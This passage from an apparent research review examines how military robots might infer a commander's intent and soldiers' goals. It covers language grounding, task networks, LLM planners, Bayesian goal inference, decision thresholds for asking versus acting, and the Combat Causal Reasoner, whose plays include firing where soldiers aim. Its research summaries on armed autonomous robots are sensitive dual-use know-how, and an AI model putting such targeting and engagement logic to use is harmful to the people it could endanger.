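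In a field experiment by Shattuck that Holder summarises, battalion commanders wrote orders that included their intent, and the company commanders under them based their own orders on these. The company commanders then received two reports of a changed situation. In one, they could no longer carry out their task but could still achieve its larger purpose. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and 6 of those 17 were poor matches. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some of them disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay".

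Trained officers therefore misread intent about half the time once the plan had broken down. A machine with a similar record would be no worse, but the finding is mainly a reason to build in checks for both people and machines.

Holder explains such failures partly by distinguishing explicit from implicit intent. Explicit intent is what orders and standing procedures state. Implicit intent consists of the expectations, beliefs and values that people absorb through shared experience. Teams that share less implicit intent need more explicit intent, and a new robot shares hardly any implicit intent with its team. Its orders would therefore have to include more of the reasons for a task, the limits on using force, the signs that a new phase of the mission has begun, and standing priorities such as helping casualties. Preparing all this could take more work than the robot saves.

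Stating priorities is one way to keep the extra material short. Holder cites an experiment by Winner and colleagues in which some intent statements prescribed particular courses of action and others ranked considerations such as risk and cost. The ranked priorities produced better shared understanding and more adaptable responses. If the resupply order ranked staying hidden above arriving on time, that one line would rule out the lights and many other bad ideas nobody had thought to list.

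Holder also sorted what a robot might do with a soldier's intent into seven types:

| Type | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Carry this object from A to B | A list of known commands, a route, a shared map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Object recognition, and whose viewpoint "behind" refers to |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Reasoning about terrain and lines of sight |
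| 4. Choosing tasks | Search the buildings in this area for threats | What counts as a threat here, and where to look |
| 5. Adapting the assignment | Break off to recover a casualty | Priorities, phases of the mission and its end state |
| 6. Several people | Handle requests from different soldiers | Team roles, and whose request comes first |
| 7. Little human input | Choose its own tasks from a desired end state | A model of risks and rewards |

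Holder considers only types 4 and above a real test of intent, since the first three specify what the robot should do and leave open only how to do it. The resupply order looks like type 1 until 2nd Squad moves, when it becomes type 5. This makes it hard to decide in advance how capable a robot must be to carry out a given order.

### The Army's research on spoken commands

Most of the Army's experiments with language dealt with the simpler types. The researchers were trying to replace the hand-held controller with speech. Stuart Young of the Army Research Laboratory described a typical exchange (Lopez, 2017, *Army teaching robots to understand language*). A soldier tells the robot to go to "that building over there", the robot asks which one, and the soldier answers "the tall one". Young said that robots had no common sense, so the researchers were giving them knowledge bases instead. A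 colleague expected it to take about 20 years to get robot teammates that understood a commander's intent.

The laboratory's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a programme with universities and companies that ran for more than a decade, concentrated on grounding. Howard, Stump and colleagues (2022), in *An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots*, describe the system it produced. Given the command "drive to the leftmost barrel", the system first divides the sentence into nested phrases using rules of grammar. It also keeps a "world model", a list of the objects that the robot has detected, with their types and positions. For each phrase, it then considers every candidate meaning (an object, an action or a spatial relation) and estimates whether the phrase refers to it. It looks for the most probable combination overall:

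Φ* = arg max ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(φᵢⱼ | γᵢⱼ, Φcᵢ, λᵢ, Υ)

Here λᵢ is a phrase, γᵢⱼ is one of its candidate meanings, and φᵢⱼ is true if the phrase has that meaning and false otherwise. Φcᵢ is the system's conclusions about the smaller phrases within λᵢ, and Υ is the world model. Because the world model differs from place to place, the same words can rightly lead to different actions.

Considering every candidate is slow. Howard and colleagues used 964 artificial instructions, modelled on how people spoke in earlier studies, to compare this method with a version that drops unlikely candidates early. With fewer than ten objects present, the second version cut the average time per instruction from about 4.5 seconds to under half a second, with similar accuracy.

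The system could also notice when a command was ambiguous. In a simulation with two traffic cones, "drive to the cone" led it to ask, "Did you mean the far cone or the right cone?" Recognising the ambiguity took less than 0.2 seconds, but composing the question took about three minutes because the system searched 551 possible phrases for the best description of each cone. A separate module was meant to do some of this work while the robot was idle. Without that preparation, a question about three cones took 205 seconds, which is far too long for a squad on the move.

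Most of the evidence from real robots comes from single demonstrations. When told to "clear the debris", a robot with arms drove to a piece of metal truss, grasped it, lifted it and put it down out of the way. Another robot switched to a route along the edge of a road when told to "go covertly", although Howard and colleagues note that this was not strictly covert. An operator told a third robot that two barrels were full, but when the robot pushed one, its force sensor indicated otherwise, and it reported the inconsistency. The user test had only two participants, both programme staff who already knew the robot.

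The Bot Language project, which ran from 2016 to 2021, studied what people say to a robot. *Bot Language* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 93 participants in total. Each participant directed a distant robot through a house-like building, with a live map and still photographs but no video. In the first three experiments, the robot only appeared to act on its own, because one hidden experimenter answered the participant and another drove the robot. In the fourth, software trained on the earlier conversations answered the participant, but a person still drove the robot. The ten participants in that experiment could complete their tasks despite occasional errors, which they dealt with by cancelling an instruction, for example.

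The experimenters considered an instruction complete only if it contained a clear action and an endpoint. "Move forward" had no endpoint, so they would ask how far to go. *ScoutBot* (2018) describes a prototype, built from the project's data, that also responded to incomplete instructions by asking for clarification instead of moving. Participants at first preferred exact distances such as "move forward 3 feet", but used more landmarks as they gained experience. This suggests that soldiers would also give looser orders as they got used to a robot, which would then have to infer more.

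ScoutBot had no world model and could not connect words to its surroundings, according to *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024). Its successor, MultiBot, could take a goal such as "scout Route Bravo ahead" and divide the work between simulated air and ground robots based on what each could do. This is close to Holder's type 4. The researchers also developed a notation that gives "turn to the left" and "make a left turn" the same meaning and records whether the speaker is giving a command or asking a question. *SCOUT* (2024), which presents the project's data, mentions later work that used this notation to direct a real ground vehicle.

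These projects made progress on parsing and grounding, but the soldier still had to specify most of the tasks. None of these systems would have inferred the task involving the batteries.

### Task networks and plays

Engineers can write the missing tasks down in advance. A hierarchical task network, a planning method that dates from the 1970s, stores a library of tasks together with one or more ways of doing each. Every way has conditions under which it applies. The planner picks one whose conditions hold, replaces the task with the smaller tasks it contains, and repeats this until only actions that the robot can carry out directly are left. For the resupply run, part of the library might be:

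- Resupply a unit: load, travel, approach, unload, move under cover.
- Travel: if the lower track is dry, take it. If it is soft, take the ridge path.
- Approach: if the green panel is showing, drive to the unloading point. If not, wait out of sight.

A robot with this library will always move under cover after unloading, and it will never switch on its lights unless someone has written a rule for it. An engineer can trace each action to a rule, and soldiers can learn the rules. But the library contains only what its writers foresaw. If no rule deals with a unit that has moved, the robot takes the water to an empty bridge or finds no plan. Writing enough rules for an infantry company would also be a very large job, and the rules would need updating whenever procedures changed.

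The Playbook approach, which the human factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed in the 2000s, lets people use such a library quickly. As in team sports, a play is a named template for a short coordinated action that people and machine both know and can adapt. A squad leader who calls the "resupply" play needs to give only the load, the unit and the deadline, and the planner fills in the rest. The leader can also specify more, from a single instruction such as "wait at the tree line" to the entire route. Soldiers already use something similar in battle drills, their rehearsed responses to common events such as an ambush.

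Plays make a system more predictable because everyone has seen the template before. They also replace much of the machine's inference with a human's choice of template. But when no play fits the situation, a tired leader may call the closest one and assume that the machine will adjust for the difference.

### What language models change

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they can supply much of the background knowledge that Holder did not expect robots to have soon. For example, nobody has to write a rule about water and batteries, because the model has already learned from text about both.

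Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *SPINE*, tested whether a robot could work out unstated tasks from deliberately incomplete orders. In one order, the speaker mentions a storm the night before and asks whether they can still drop off supplies today. The robot has to infer that it should inspect the route for damage. Its planner gives a language model (GPT-4) the order, a map in text form and a list of available behaviours, one of which is to ask the user for clarification. The model outputs a goal and its reasoning, followed by a few proposed actions. A separate program, the validator, checks that each action is properly formed and that the map contains a path to its destination, and sends any errors back to the model. The robot carries out the actions, updates its map and plans again.

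In simulation, the planner completed 94.3% of its missions. A version that received step-by-step instructions completed all of them in about the same time, but needed four messages from the user instead of one. On a real robot in an office park, the planner succeeded on every attempt, although Ravichandran and colleagues ran each mission only one to three times.

In simulation, the robot failed by leaving out necessary steps. When asked why communications were down, it found one damaged tower and declared the mission complete without inspecting the next. The model also tended to invent paths and places to explore. The validator caught these, and it helped more as the researchers removed more of the map.

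The same group then worked with the Army Research Laboratory on a team of one drone and one ground robot. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, report that the ground robot completed 9 of 11 missions on its own. In one, it found a black vehicle at the beginning of a driveway even though the order mistakenly placed it at the end. The two failures had causes other than misreading an order. In one, blowing leaves interfered with the laser sensor and the robot lost track of its position. In the other, the robot lost its radio connection to the language model, which ran elsewhere.

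The two robots also responded to a chemical spill. The order did not specify what to look for, so the system had to infer that barrels and people mattered. It succeeded in five of six trials, while a ground robot with neither the drone nor a map failed all three of its own. There were few trials, and none involved gunfire or radio jamming. Still, the robots inferred tasks outdoors that a person had to spell out for the Army's earlier systems.

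### Omitted and dangerous steps

Completing the stated task is only part of serving a commander's intent. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether language models avoid dangers that an instruction leaves unstated. In one example, a person tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table fulfils the instruction, but putting it in a drawer also keeps it away from the child. The researchers tested 23 language models on 1,044 such tasks without telling the models which actions were dangerous.

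The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous one on more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best on safety, and nearly a fifth of its workable plans were still dangerous. Across all the models, the share of tasks that a model planned both successfully and safely (*S*) was almost exactly the product of two separate abilities:

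*S* ≈ *F* × *SI*

*F* is how often the plan achieves the goal, and *SI* is how often the model avoids the danger, whether or not its plan works. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, had an *F* of 99.3% but an *SI* of 56.7%.

Larger models were not much better at the second ability. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to *F* but only 4.5 to *SI*. Three proprietary reasoning models did considerably better, with an *SI* between 71% and 81%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. But the study shows that success rates like those of the outdoor robots can hide a second kind of failure.

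The models also did worse on social norms and privacy than on physical dangers. Many micro-objectives in a squad are closer to norms than to dangers. A robot can detect a ditch with its sensors, but to work out a rifleman's field of fire it needs information about roughly how soldiers divide up the ground. The results for norms may therefore be the better guide to military use, although Zhang and colleagues did not test military tasks.

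*SIMMER* (2026) sorts similar failures in kitchen tasks into three groups, and each has a counterpart in the resupply run:

- The model loses track of how one object affects another. It cuts vegetables on a board that has just held raw meat, or stows the batteries under a leaking water can.
- The model skips a step that people take for granted. It doesn't wash a dirty egg before cracking it, or check for the green panel before approaching.
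- The model stops thinking once it has reached the goal. It leaves the oven on, or stays parked beside the bridge after unloading.

Most of the failures in *SIMMER* were irreversible, so noticing them afterwards would not have helped.

Stating the requirement helps to some extent. In *SPOC* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 24% on meeting safety constraints when the instructions stated them and 0% when it had to infer them. The smallest models, with fewer than 7 billion parameters, often scored zero either way. This is a problem for the Army because small models are the easiest to run on board a robot, and the outdoor trials showed the risk of relying on a radio link to a larger model.

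Leaders can't restate every constraint in every order, and under Army doctrine they shouldn't. But engineers could write the squad's standing procedures into the validator once. The language model would then propose a plan from its broad knowledge, and the written rules would reject lights at night or a path through a field of fire. SPINE's validator would have allowed the lights because it checked only whether an action was well formed and physically possible. Pairing the model with written rules uses language models and task networks for what each does best. When no rule covers a case, the machine still has to decide whether to rely on its own inference.

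### When to ask and when to act

Suppose that the robot reaches the footbridge and finds nobody there, but detects soldiers uphill. It infers that 2nd Squad has moved and that it should follow. Let *p* be the probability that this inference is right, *L* the loss if the robot acts on it and is wrong, and *q* the cost of asking the squad leader. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the robot should ask when:

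(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*

If a wrong action leads to a loss of 30 units (*L*) in time and danger, and a question leads to a loss of 2 (*q*), a robot that is 90% sure should ask, because acting would lose 3 units on average. At 95%, the average loss from acting falls to 1.5, so the robot should go ahead. The threshold is 1 − *q*/*L*, or about 93%.

The robot needs to be surer before acting without asking when a mistake would do more harm. If switching on the lights could carry a penalty of 300, the robot should ask unless it is more than 99.3% sure. If stowing the batteries badly would carry a penalty of only 3, it should ask only when it is less than a third sure. The penalty for asking can also rise, for instance when a radio message might reveal the squad's position. If it rises from 2 to 5, the robot in the earlier example, where a mistake carries a penalty of 30, should act if it is more than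 83% sure.

Above all, the rule assumes that *p* is well calibrated, meaning that the robot is right about 95% of the time when it reports being 95% sure. If it is right only 85% of the time, acting carries an average loss of 4.5, yet the robot will keep acting without asking, even though asking carries a loss of only 2. This could happen with the lights. Nearly everything written about driving at dusk treats turning them on as correct, so a language model could be very confident about it and wrong for reasons that its training text seldom mentions. Engineers can measure calibration by comparing reported confidence with results over many orders, but the comparison holds only for orders and conditions like the ones they tested.

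The rule also assumes that asking always leads to the right action. In *SAIN* (2026), a study of robots that search for a described target, dialogue reduced failed searches from 442 to 373. Failures in which the robot reached the right area but did not finish there successfully fell by more than half, but failures in which it stopped somewhere else rose from 106 to 191. A squad leader can also misunderstand a question. If 3% of answers still lead to the wrong action, the expected penalty for asking is 2.9 instead of 2, which is barely lower than the penalty for acting at 90% confidence.

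Asking also requires somebody who is free to answer. When the radio is jammed or the squad leader is under fire, the robot's alternative to acting is to do something safe, such as waiting under cover, and the loss from doing that replaces *q*. Later sections discuss the further clues the robot may get from watching its teammates, and the separate question of whether it has the authority to act on a good inference.

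Deciding separately whether to ask about each inference can also miss their combined risk. If the robot is 95% sure of each of the six micro-objectives and a mistake in any of them causes a loss of 30, the rule tells it to act on all six without asking. The average total loss is then 9. A single back-brief before departure might take time equivalent to a loss of 4, but it might also expose several mistakes at once, and it would be worthwhile if it caught at least 45% of them.

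The squad leader can reject the lights as soon as the robot mentions them. Omissions are harder to catch, because the robot assigns no probability to a step it has not identified, and a back-brief that leaves out the batteries gives the leader nothing to correct. Holder's review includes a method that human teams use to catch omissions, which is to ask a teammate pointed questions instead of just listening to the plan. The leader might ask the robot what will happen to the batteries if a water can leaks.

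## Anticipating what teammates will do

A back-brief covers what the robot will do if the plan holds. But once the squad is moving, soldiers turn, stop or run to help someone without announcing it, and many micro-objectives depend on what a particular soldier does next. The robot can't keep asking, so it has to infer much of this by watching them.

Soldiers anticipate what their teammates will do all the time. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human-Agent Communication*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, attribute this to "theory of mind", the ability to recognise what others think, want and intend. Software agents lack this ability, so they have difficulty anticipating what their teammates will do or need to know. But Barnes and colleagues do not think a machine needs a complete substitute for it, and suggest that a rougher model of people's goals and roles may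 be enough.

### Four steps from watching to helping

A machine that anticipates people typically works in four steps. First, it senses where they are and what they are doing. Second, it scores how likely each of their possible goals is, a step called goal inference. Third, it uses the most likely goals to forecast their next action. Fourth, it chooses a complementary action, one that helps with what they are about to do without duplicating it or getting in the way.

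Satellite positioning can locate the soldiers, and sensors on their equipment can detect some of their actions. *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon* (Tweedell, 2022), an Army briefing, describes software that uses motion-sensor data to tell whether a soldier is raising a weapon, aiming steadily, tracking a target, switching targets, firing or doing none of these. The software labelled the actions in real time with 95% accuracy. If its errors are independent, it gets ten labels in a row right only about 60% of the time, so the later steps have to tolerate some wrong labels.

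Researchers have also recorded soldiers' gaze, pupil size, and heart and brain activity to predict how well a squad shares an understanding of its situation, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers train tech tools based on Soldier sensory data*. But these signals do not directly reveal a soldier's goal. A soldier who raises a rifle, for example, may have seen an enemy or may only be checking a window.

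### Inferring a goal from what it costs

The usual way to get from actions to goals is Bayes' rule. Let *G* be a possible goal and *O* the observed actions. Then:

P(*G* | *O*) = P(*O* | *G*) × P(*G*) / Σ P(*O* | *G′*) × P(*G′*)

P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(*O* | *G*) is how likely the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. The sum runs over all candidate goals *G′*, so the probabilities add up to 1.

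The hard part is P(*O* | *G*). Engineers could write down every way of pursuing every goal, but the list would be enormous. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to avoid the list by running an ordinary planning program on each goal twice. The first run finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions. The second finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without them. If *c*(*G*, *O*) and *c*(*G*, not *O*) are the costs of these two plans, then:

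Δ = *c*(*G*, *O*) − *c*(*G*, not *O*)

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

A goal becomes more likely when the observed actions are an efficient way to reach it and the alternatives are inefficient. The positive number β sets how strongly the machine assumes that people choose efficient plans. When β is close to zero, the observed actions barely change the machine's estimate of the goal.

Suppose a rifleman gets up and runs through a gap in a hedge. The cargo robot compares two places the rifleman may be heading, a wounded soldier behind a wall and the automatic rifleman, who may need ammunition. The cost is the distance in metres, and β is 0.05.

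| Destination | Distance through the gap | Distance another way | Δ | P(*O* given *G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded soldier | 60 | 90 | −30 | 82% |
| Automatic rifleman | 80 | 60 | +20 | 27% |

If both destinations seemed equally likely at first, the probability that the rifleman is going to the wounded soldier is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.27), or about 75%. But if the automatic rifleman has just shouted for ammunition, the robot might have started with an 80% probability that the rifleman was going to him. After the same run through the gap, the probability that the rifleman is going to the wounded soldier is then 43%, so the automatic rifleman is still the more likely destination.

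To forecast the next action, the robot averages over the goals:

P(next action) = Σ P(next action | *G*) × P(*G* | *O*)

Suppose the path forks after the gap, and a soldier would turn left 90% of the time to reach the wounded soldier but only 20% of the time to reach the automatic rifleman. If the chance is 75% that the soldier is heading for the wounded soldier and 25% for the rifleman, the chance of a left turn is about 73%.

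The robot must then decide whether to set off with the medical kit or wait. If moving early gains *g* when the forecast is right and loses *l* when it is wrong, the robot should move when the probability of being right exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of 20 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 67%, so a 75% chance of being right is enough. If a wrong move would take the robot across somebody's field of fire, raising the loss to 200, the threshold rises to 91% and the robot should wait.

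Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, including parcel deliveries, kitchen tasks and attacks on computer networks. The method had to identify the true goal from between two and twenty candidates after seeing only some of the actions. With an exact planner and 30% of the actions visible, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in at least 93% of the problems of each kind. With 10% visible, the figure ranged from 75% to 100%, but in a word puzzle with twenty possible answers, an average of six tied for first. A robot that sees only some of a teammate's actions can therefore often narrow down the goal, though it may be left with several equally good guesses.

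Speed was a bigger obstacle. The exact planner took up to 35 minutes on a problem. A faster planner took less than a minute, but on the word puzzle it missed the true answer in about a quarter of cases, even when given every action. Computers are much faster now, but a squad's situation can change within seconds.

Early guesses can also be wrong even when the method is working properly. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, someone takes a roundabout route across a grid towards one of six destinations. The method first rates three wrong destinations as most likely, then two, and identifies the right one only after the eleventh step. Their earlier version, which assumed that people always take the shortest route, would have ruled out all six.

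### The Combat Causal Reasoner

A field test from the same year took a more direct approach. In *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control*, Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2010) describe a system that Honeywell and the defence contractor SAIC developed for a ground robot with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The soldiers already understood the battle, so the robot would infer the situation from their actions instead of having to understand the battle itself.

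Six small programs, called perceivers, collected the information:

- The target perceiver estimated where the enemy was from the soldiers' positions, the direction of their weapons and their use of the trigger.
- The gunfire perceiver detected enemy fire nearby. Its acoustic sensors were simulated.
- The weapon perceiver counted shots and reloads to work out who was short of ammunition.
- The health perceiver estimated stress from variations in heart rate, using a chest harness.
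- The formation perceiver recognised the squad's formation from satellite positions.
- The voice perceiver let a soldier override the system and choose a play by speaking.

A reasoning program then selected one of six plays:

| Rank | Play | Conditions | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow | No other play is active | Stays about 5 metres behind the machine gunner |
| 2 | Attack posture | Enemy detected, and at least two soldiers have their safety catches off | Moves 10 metres out to one side of the squad |
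| 3 | Fire support | As for attack posture, plus recent friendly fire | Moves to the same position and fires where the soldiers are aiming |
| 4 | Resupply a soldier | Recent friendly fire, and a soldier is out of ammunition | Moves directly behind that soldier |
| 5 | Resupply itself | Recent friendly fire, the robot is out of ammunition, and it has a resupply point | Goes to the resupply point |
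| 6 | Support an incapacitated soldier | Enemy detected, recent friendly fire, and a soldier is under stress and not firing | Places itself between that soldier and the enemy |

When several sets of conditions hold at once, the robot uses the ranks to choose which play to run. The higher number evidently wins, since the conditions for fire support include those for attack posture and the robot would otherwise never reach the third play. This is a cruder form of goal inference than the Bayesian method. The engineers had worked out in advance what each combination of signals probably meant, and the robot looked it up. This makes the method fast and fairly easy for soldiers to learn.

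For the test, five people formed a friendly unit: a squad leader, a team leader, a fire team member, a machine gunner and a non-commissioned officer in charge of the robot. Some were Iraq war veterans, and others had no infantry experience and received basic training first. They repeatedly attacked a fixed position in an open area about 75 by 25 metres, using airsoft guns, which fire plastic pellets. One person played the enemy. In some runs, the robot's controller chose its plays and steered it with a joystick. In the others, the system chose and carried out the plays while the controller monitored the robot as needed.

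The controller spent about 70% of the mission time steering the robot under remote control, but only about 10% monitoring it when it was autonomous. Excluding the first two autonomous trials, monitoring took 2.9% of the time, which suggests that the controller soon felt able to look away. Under remote control, the controller usually stood upright and took no part in the fight. When the robot was autonomous, the controller could take cover and shoot, and reported less mental effort and time pressure.

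Data traffic fell about 73-fold, from roughly 484 to 6.6 kilobytes per second, because the soldiers' sensors sent short readings instead of the data stream that remote control required. Dorneich and colleagues estimated that each additional soldier would add less than 2 kilobytes per second, so a nine-soldier squad would need under 18.

Participants rated the robot about equally in both conditions on whether it behaved appropriately and did what they expected. Dorneich and colleagues conclude that the squad gained a fighter without the robot contributing any less. But with five raters, only a very large difference would have been detectable, and the results don't show how often the robot chose the right play.

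The attention figures also call for caution. They come from a single controller, whom the researchers had told in detail what the robot would do. The researchers took the remote-control figure from the log of joystick commands, but for the other condition they timed how long the controller kept a hand raised to signal monitoring. They did not strictly counterbalance the order of the trials, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The scenarios were short and scripted, the experimenter directed the enemy to suit them, and six plays covered everything the robot had to do. A drop from 70% to 10% is large enough that some saving of attention is probably real, but it might not hold in a situation that none of the plays fits.

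### Noticing that the squad's goal has changed

The next step was to infer goals that no single trigger reveals. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes software for a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers on reconnaissance. The software uses the soldiers' positions and whatever the robot overhears them say. When somebody shouts "Man down", it turns the words into facts (a person on the robot's team is injured).

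The software then searches for a series of events that would explain these facts and its earlier observations. It compares the soldiers' inferred actions with a library of known team plans and takes each soldier's goal from the closest match. The match can be approximate, so the method can still work when some actions are missing or wrongly labelled.

Gillespie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a scripted sniper attack. The software interpreted a shout to mean either that somebody had just been shot or that somebody had been injured earlier and the speaker was only then mentioning it. By this point, two of the three soldiers had stopped investigating their route and were dealing with the sniper, but the software still attributed the old goal to them. It detected the change only after one of them took up a defensive position behind a tree.

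A method that waits for evidence will always have some delay, and here the delay came when the soldiers most needed the robot to change what it was doing. The demonstration also omitted the last step, in which the robot would change its own goal based on what it had inferred. Gillespie and colleagues left measurements of accuracy for later work.

### What people gain from a robot that acts early

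Experiments outside the military measured more of the benefit of anticipation. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007), people built ten carts with a simulated robot in a video game. The person brought the parts, and the robot fetched the tools. A reactive version of the robot waited to see which parts were on the workbench before choosing a tool. An anticipatory version learned which tool each person tended to need next and fetched it early if this was likely to save time on average.

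Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people and analysed the performance of 27. People's best times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot than with the reactive one. Their average times were also shorter, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect was clearer in the wait between a person putting down a part and the robot using its tool. In the second half of the session, this wait totalled about 14 seconds per cart with the reactive robot and 7 with the anticipatory one.

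Anticipation affected people's opinions more than their speed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's contribution to a fluent interaction at 5.7 when it anticipated their actions and 4.1 when it only reacted, and its apparent commitment to the team's success at 5.0 and 2.8. But both groups rated their trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time between 6 and 7. One person praised the reactive robot because it "never let the human down with its predictability". People can apparently trust a robot that only reacts as much as one that anticipates, at least in a game where nothing bad can happen.

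The robot's anticipation also depended on its partner being consistent. In simulations with a partner who always brought the same part next, the robot began fetching the tool in advance on the fifth attempt. With a partner who did so only 70% of the time, it waited for twelve attempts before fetching the tool in advance. Some real participants made anticipation harder because they noticed the robot's behaviour changing and tried different building orders to find out what it was doing. Hoffman and Breazeal had not told them that the robot would adapt, and several said afterwards that the team would have done better if they had known. A squad could avoid this problem with a short briefing on how its robot adapts.

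*Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, a follow-up by Hoffman and Breazeal, found that another anticipatory robot was significantly more efficient and fluent than its reactive counterpart. Untrained people who worked with it also blamed themselves more. In a talk at the French laboratory LAAS, Breazeal reported an experiment with 33 participants in which the anticipatory version was about twice as fast, so the gain in speed varies a good deal with the task. All of these experiments repeated the same short task many times, which is more like a squad's drills than combat.

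### Working with unfamiliar people

Hoffman and Breazeal's first robot had to learn each person's habits from nothing. A squad that receives a replacement during an operation can't wait for that. Researchers call the ability to work immediately with a new partner "zero-shot coordination", and usually test it in versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must deliver dishes without blocking each other. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself often does badly with people, because it has learned habits that only its copies share. Researchers therefore train agents with many different simulated partners.

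*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS, which sorts its simulated partners into a number of strategies and learns how to respond to each. With a new partner, it predicts the next action under every strategy and then checks which predictions were right. If *w* is the weight of a strategy, *p* the probability that the strategy gave to the partner's actual action, and *K* the number of strategies, the update has two parts:

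*w′* ∝ *w* × *p*^η

new *w* = (1 − α) × *w′* + α / *K*

With η set to 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line spreads a small share α of the total weight evenly over all the strategies, in case the partner has just changed strategy.

This could shorten the kind of delay that the reconnaissance robot had with the sniper. Suppose a rifleman has been moving towards a casualty for so long that the robot gives the only other goal, taking cover, a probability of 0.01%. A sniper then opens fire, and each of the rifleman's movements is now three times as likely if he is taking cover as if he is still heading for the casualty. With Bayes' rule alone, the robot needs nine movements to rate taking cover as the more likely goal. With α at 10%, the probability of taking cover never falls below 5%, and three movements are enough. However, the robot can then never be more than 95% sure of either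 goal, which rules out early actions that need more confidence.

In tests with simulated partners who changed strategy halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without this sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half. In a study with 119 human participants, teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of two other agents. Participants also rated it higher on fluency and trust than the simpler of the two. However, TALENTS can adapt only to partners whose behaviour resembles something in its training data.

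In the newest study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the surroundings as well as the partners. They trained an agent with different partners in thousands of computer-generated kitchens and had it predict what the whole kitchen would look like a moment later. To predict this well, the agent had to anticipate its partner's moves. In a simpler task where two agents had to meet at the same place, it scored about twice as high as the best earlier method when both the partner and the locations were new.

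In the *Overcooked* test, 73 people each played with six different agents. The new agent achieved the highest scores even though, unlike four of the other five, it had never trained in those kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptive, and found it less frustrating and less often in their way. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and it adapted to its simulated partners' skill. It put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the soup if the partner was skilled, but otherwise went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

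These agents can cooperate with strangers in new places without practicing together first, which the squad robots of 2010 and 2015 could not do. But a kitchen game is still very different from working in a squad. Everyone in the game is trying to make the same soup, the agent can see the whole kitchen, and a collision causes a delay of a second or two. Most tests also pair one person with one agent, though *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which had 30 participants, included teams of two people and one agent.

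Other work addresses the limits of a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that uses a language model to infer what a person is trying to do. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses and favours those that fit the latest observations. With 12 participants, it identified the person's goal more accurately than the existing system CASPER. This approach might let a squad robot consider goals that no engineer had listed, though a language model could also suggest plausible goals that no soldier would have.

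### How forecasts go wrong

All these methods assume that people act sensibly given their goals. But soldiers under fire may freeze, run past good cover or go back for a dropped magazine. The robot in the hedge example can allow for this by lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01, but the run through the gap then implies only a 56% chance, instead of 75%, that the wounded soldier is the goal. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that their agent predicted people's movements better when those people played well. If squads are similar, forecasts will be worst for the least experienced soldiers, who may need the most help.

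Measuring stress directly is not easy either. Dorneich and colleagues could not make their scenarios realistic enough to consistently trigger the play for an incapacitated soldier. Drills are probably a better remedy, because they make people act alike under pressure. A robot that knows the squad's ambush drill can expect the squad to follow it, even when it isn't the most efficient plan.

A deliberate feint causes a different kind of error. The rifleman might run through the gap only to draw the enemy's attention, and a robot that followed with the medical kit would put itself and the kit in danger. Adding "feint" to the robot's list of possible goals helps only a little. If the robot starts with 45% on each real destination and 10% on a feint that looks exactly like a run to the wounded soldier, observing the run raises the probability of a feint only to about 14%. Watching more closely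 won't reveal a good feint early because it looks like the real thing, so the robot has to learn about it from the order or by radio.

Inferring goals takes much more computation when a teammate may have several at once. Ramírez and Geffner's method can treat a combination of goals as a single goal, but five goals make 31 combinations, and each needs two runs of the planner. A whole squad has too many combinations to test. If each of nine soldiers could have any of four goals, there are 262,144 possibilities. Gillespie and colleagues' library of team plans avoids this by including only the combinations that soldiers have trained for, so it may misidentify an improvised one. Even a correct inference does not determine whom to help. If two soldiers run out of ammunition at the same time, the Combat Causal Reasoner's conditions apply to both.

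Missing data is easier to handle than data that looks normal but is wrong. A compass error of five degrees moves an estimated target 200 metres away by more than 17 metres, a serious error for a robot that fires where the soldiers aim. A failed sensor can also look like a change in behaviour. If the trigger sensor broke on the rifle of a soldier who was tense but still shooting, the Combat Causal Reasoner would register a soldier under stress who had stopped firing. Its highest-ranked play would then send the robot between that soldier and the enemy, into the line of fire. To prevent this, each sensor would need to report regularly that it is working, and the robot would need to fall back on following when a report does not arrive. But regular reports would give the enemy more radio transmissions to locate.

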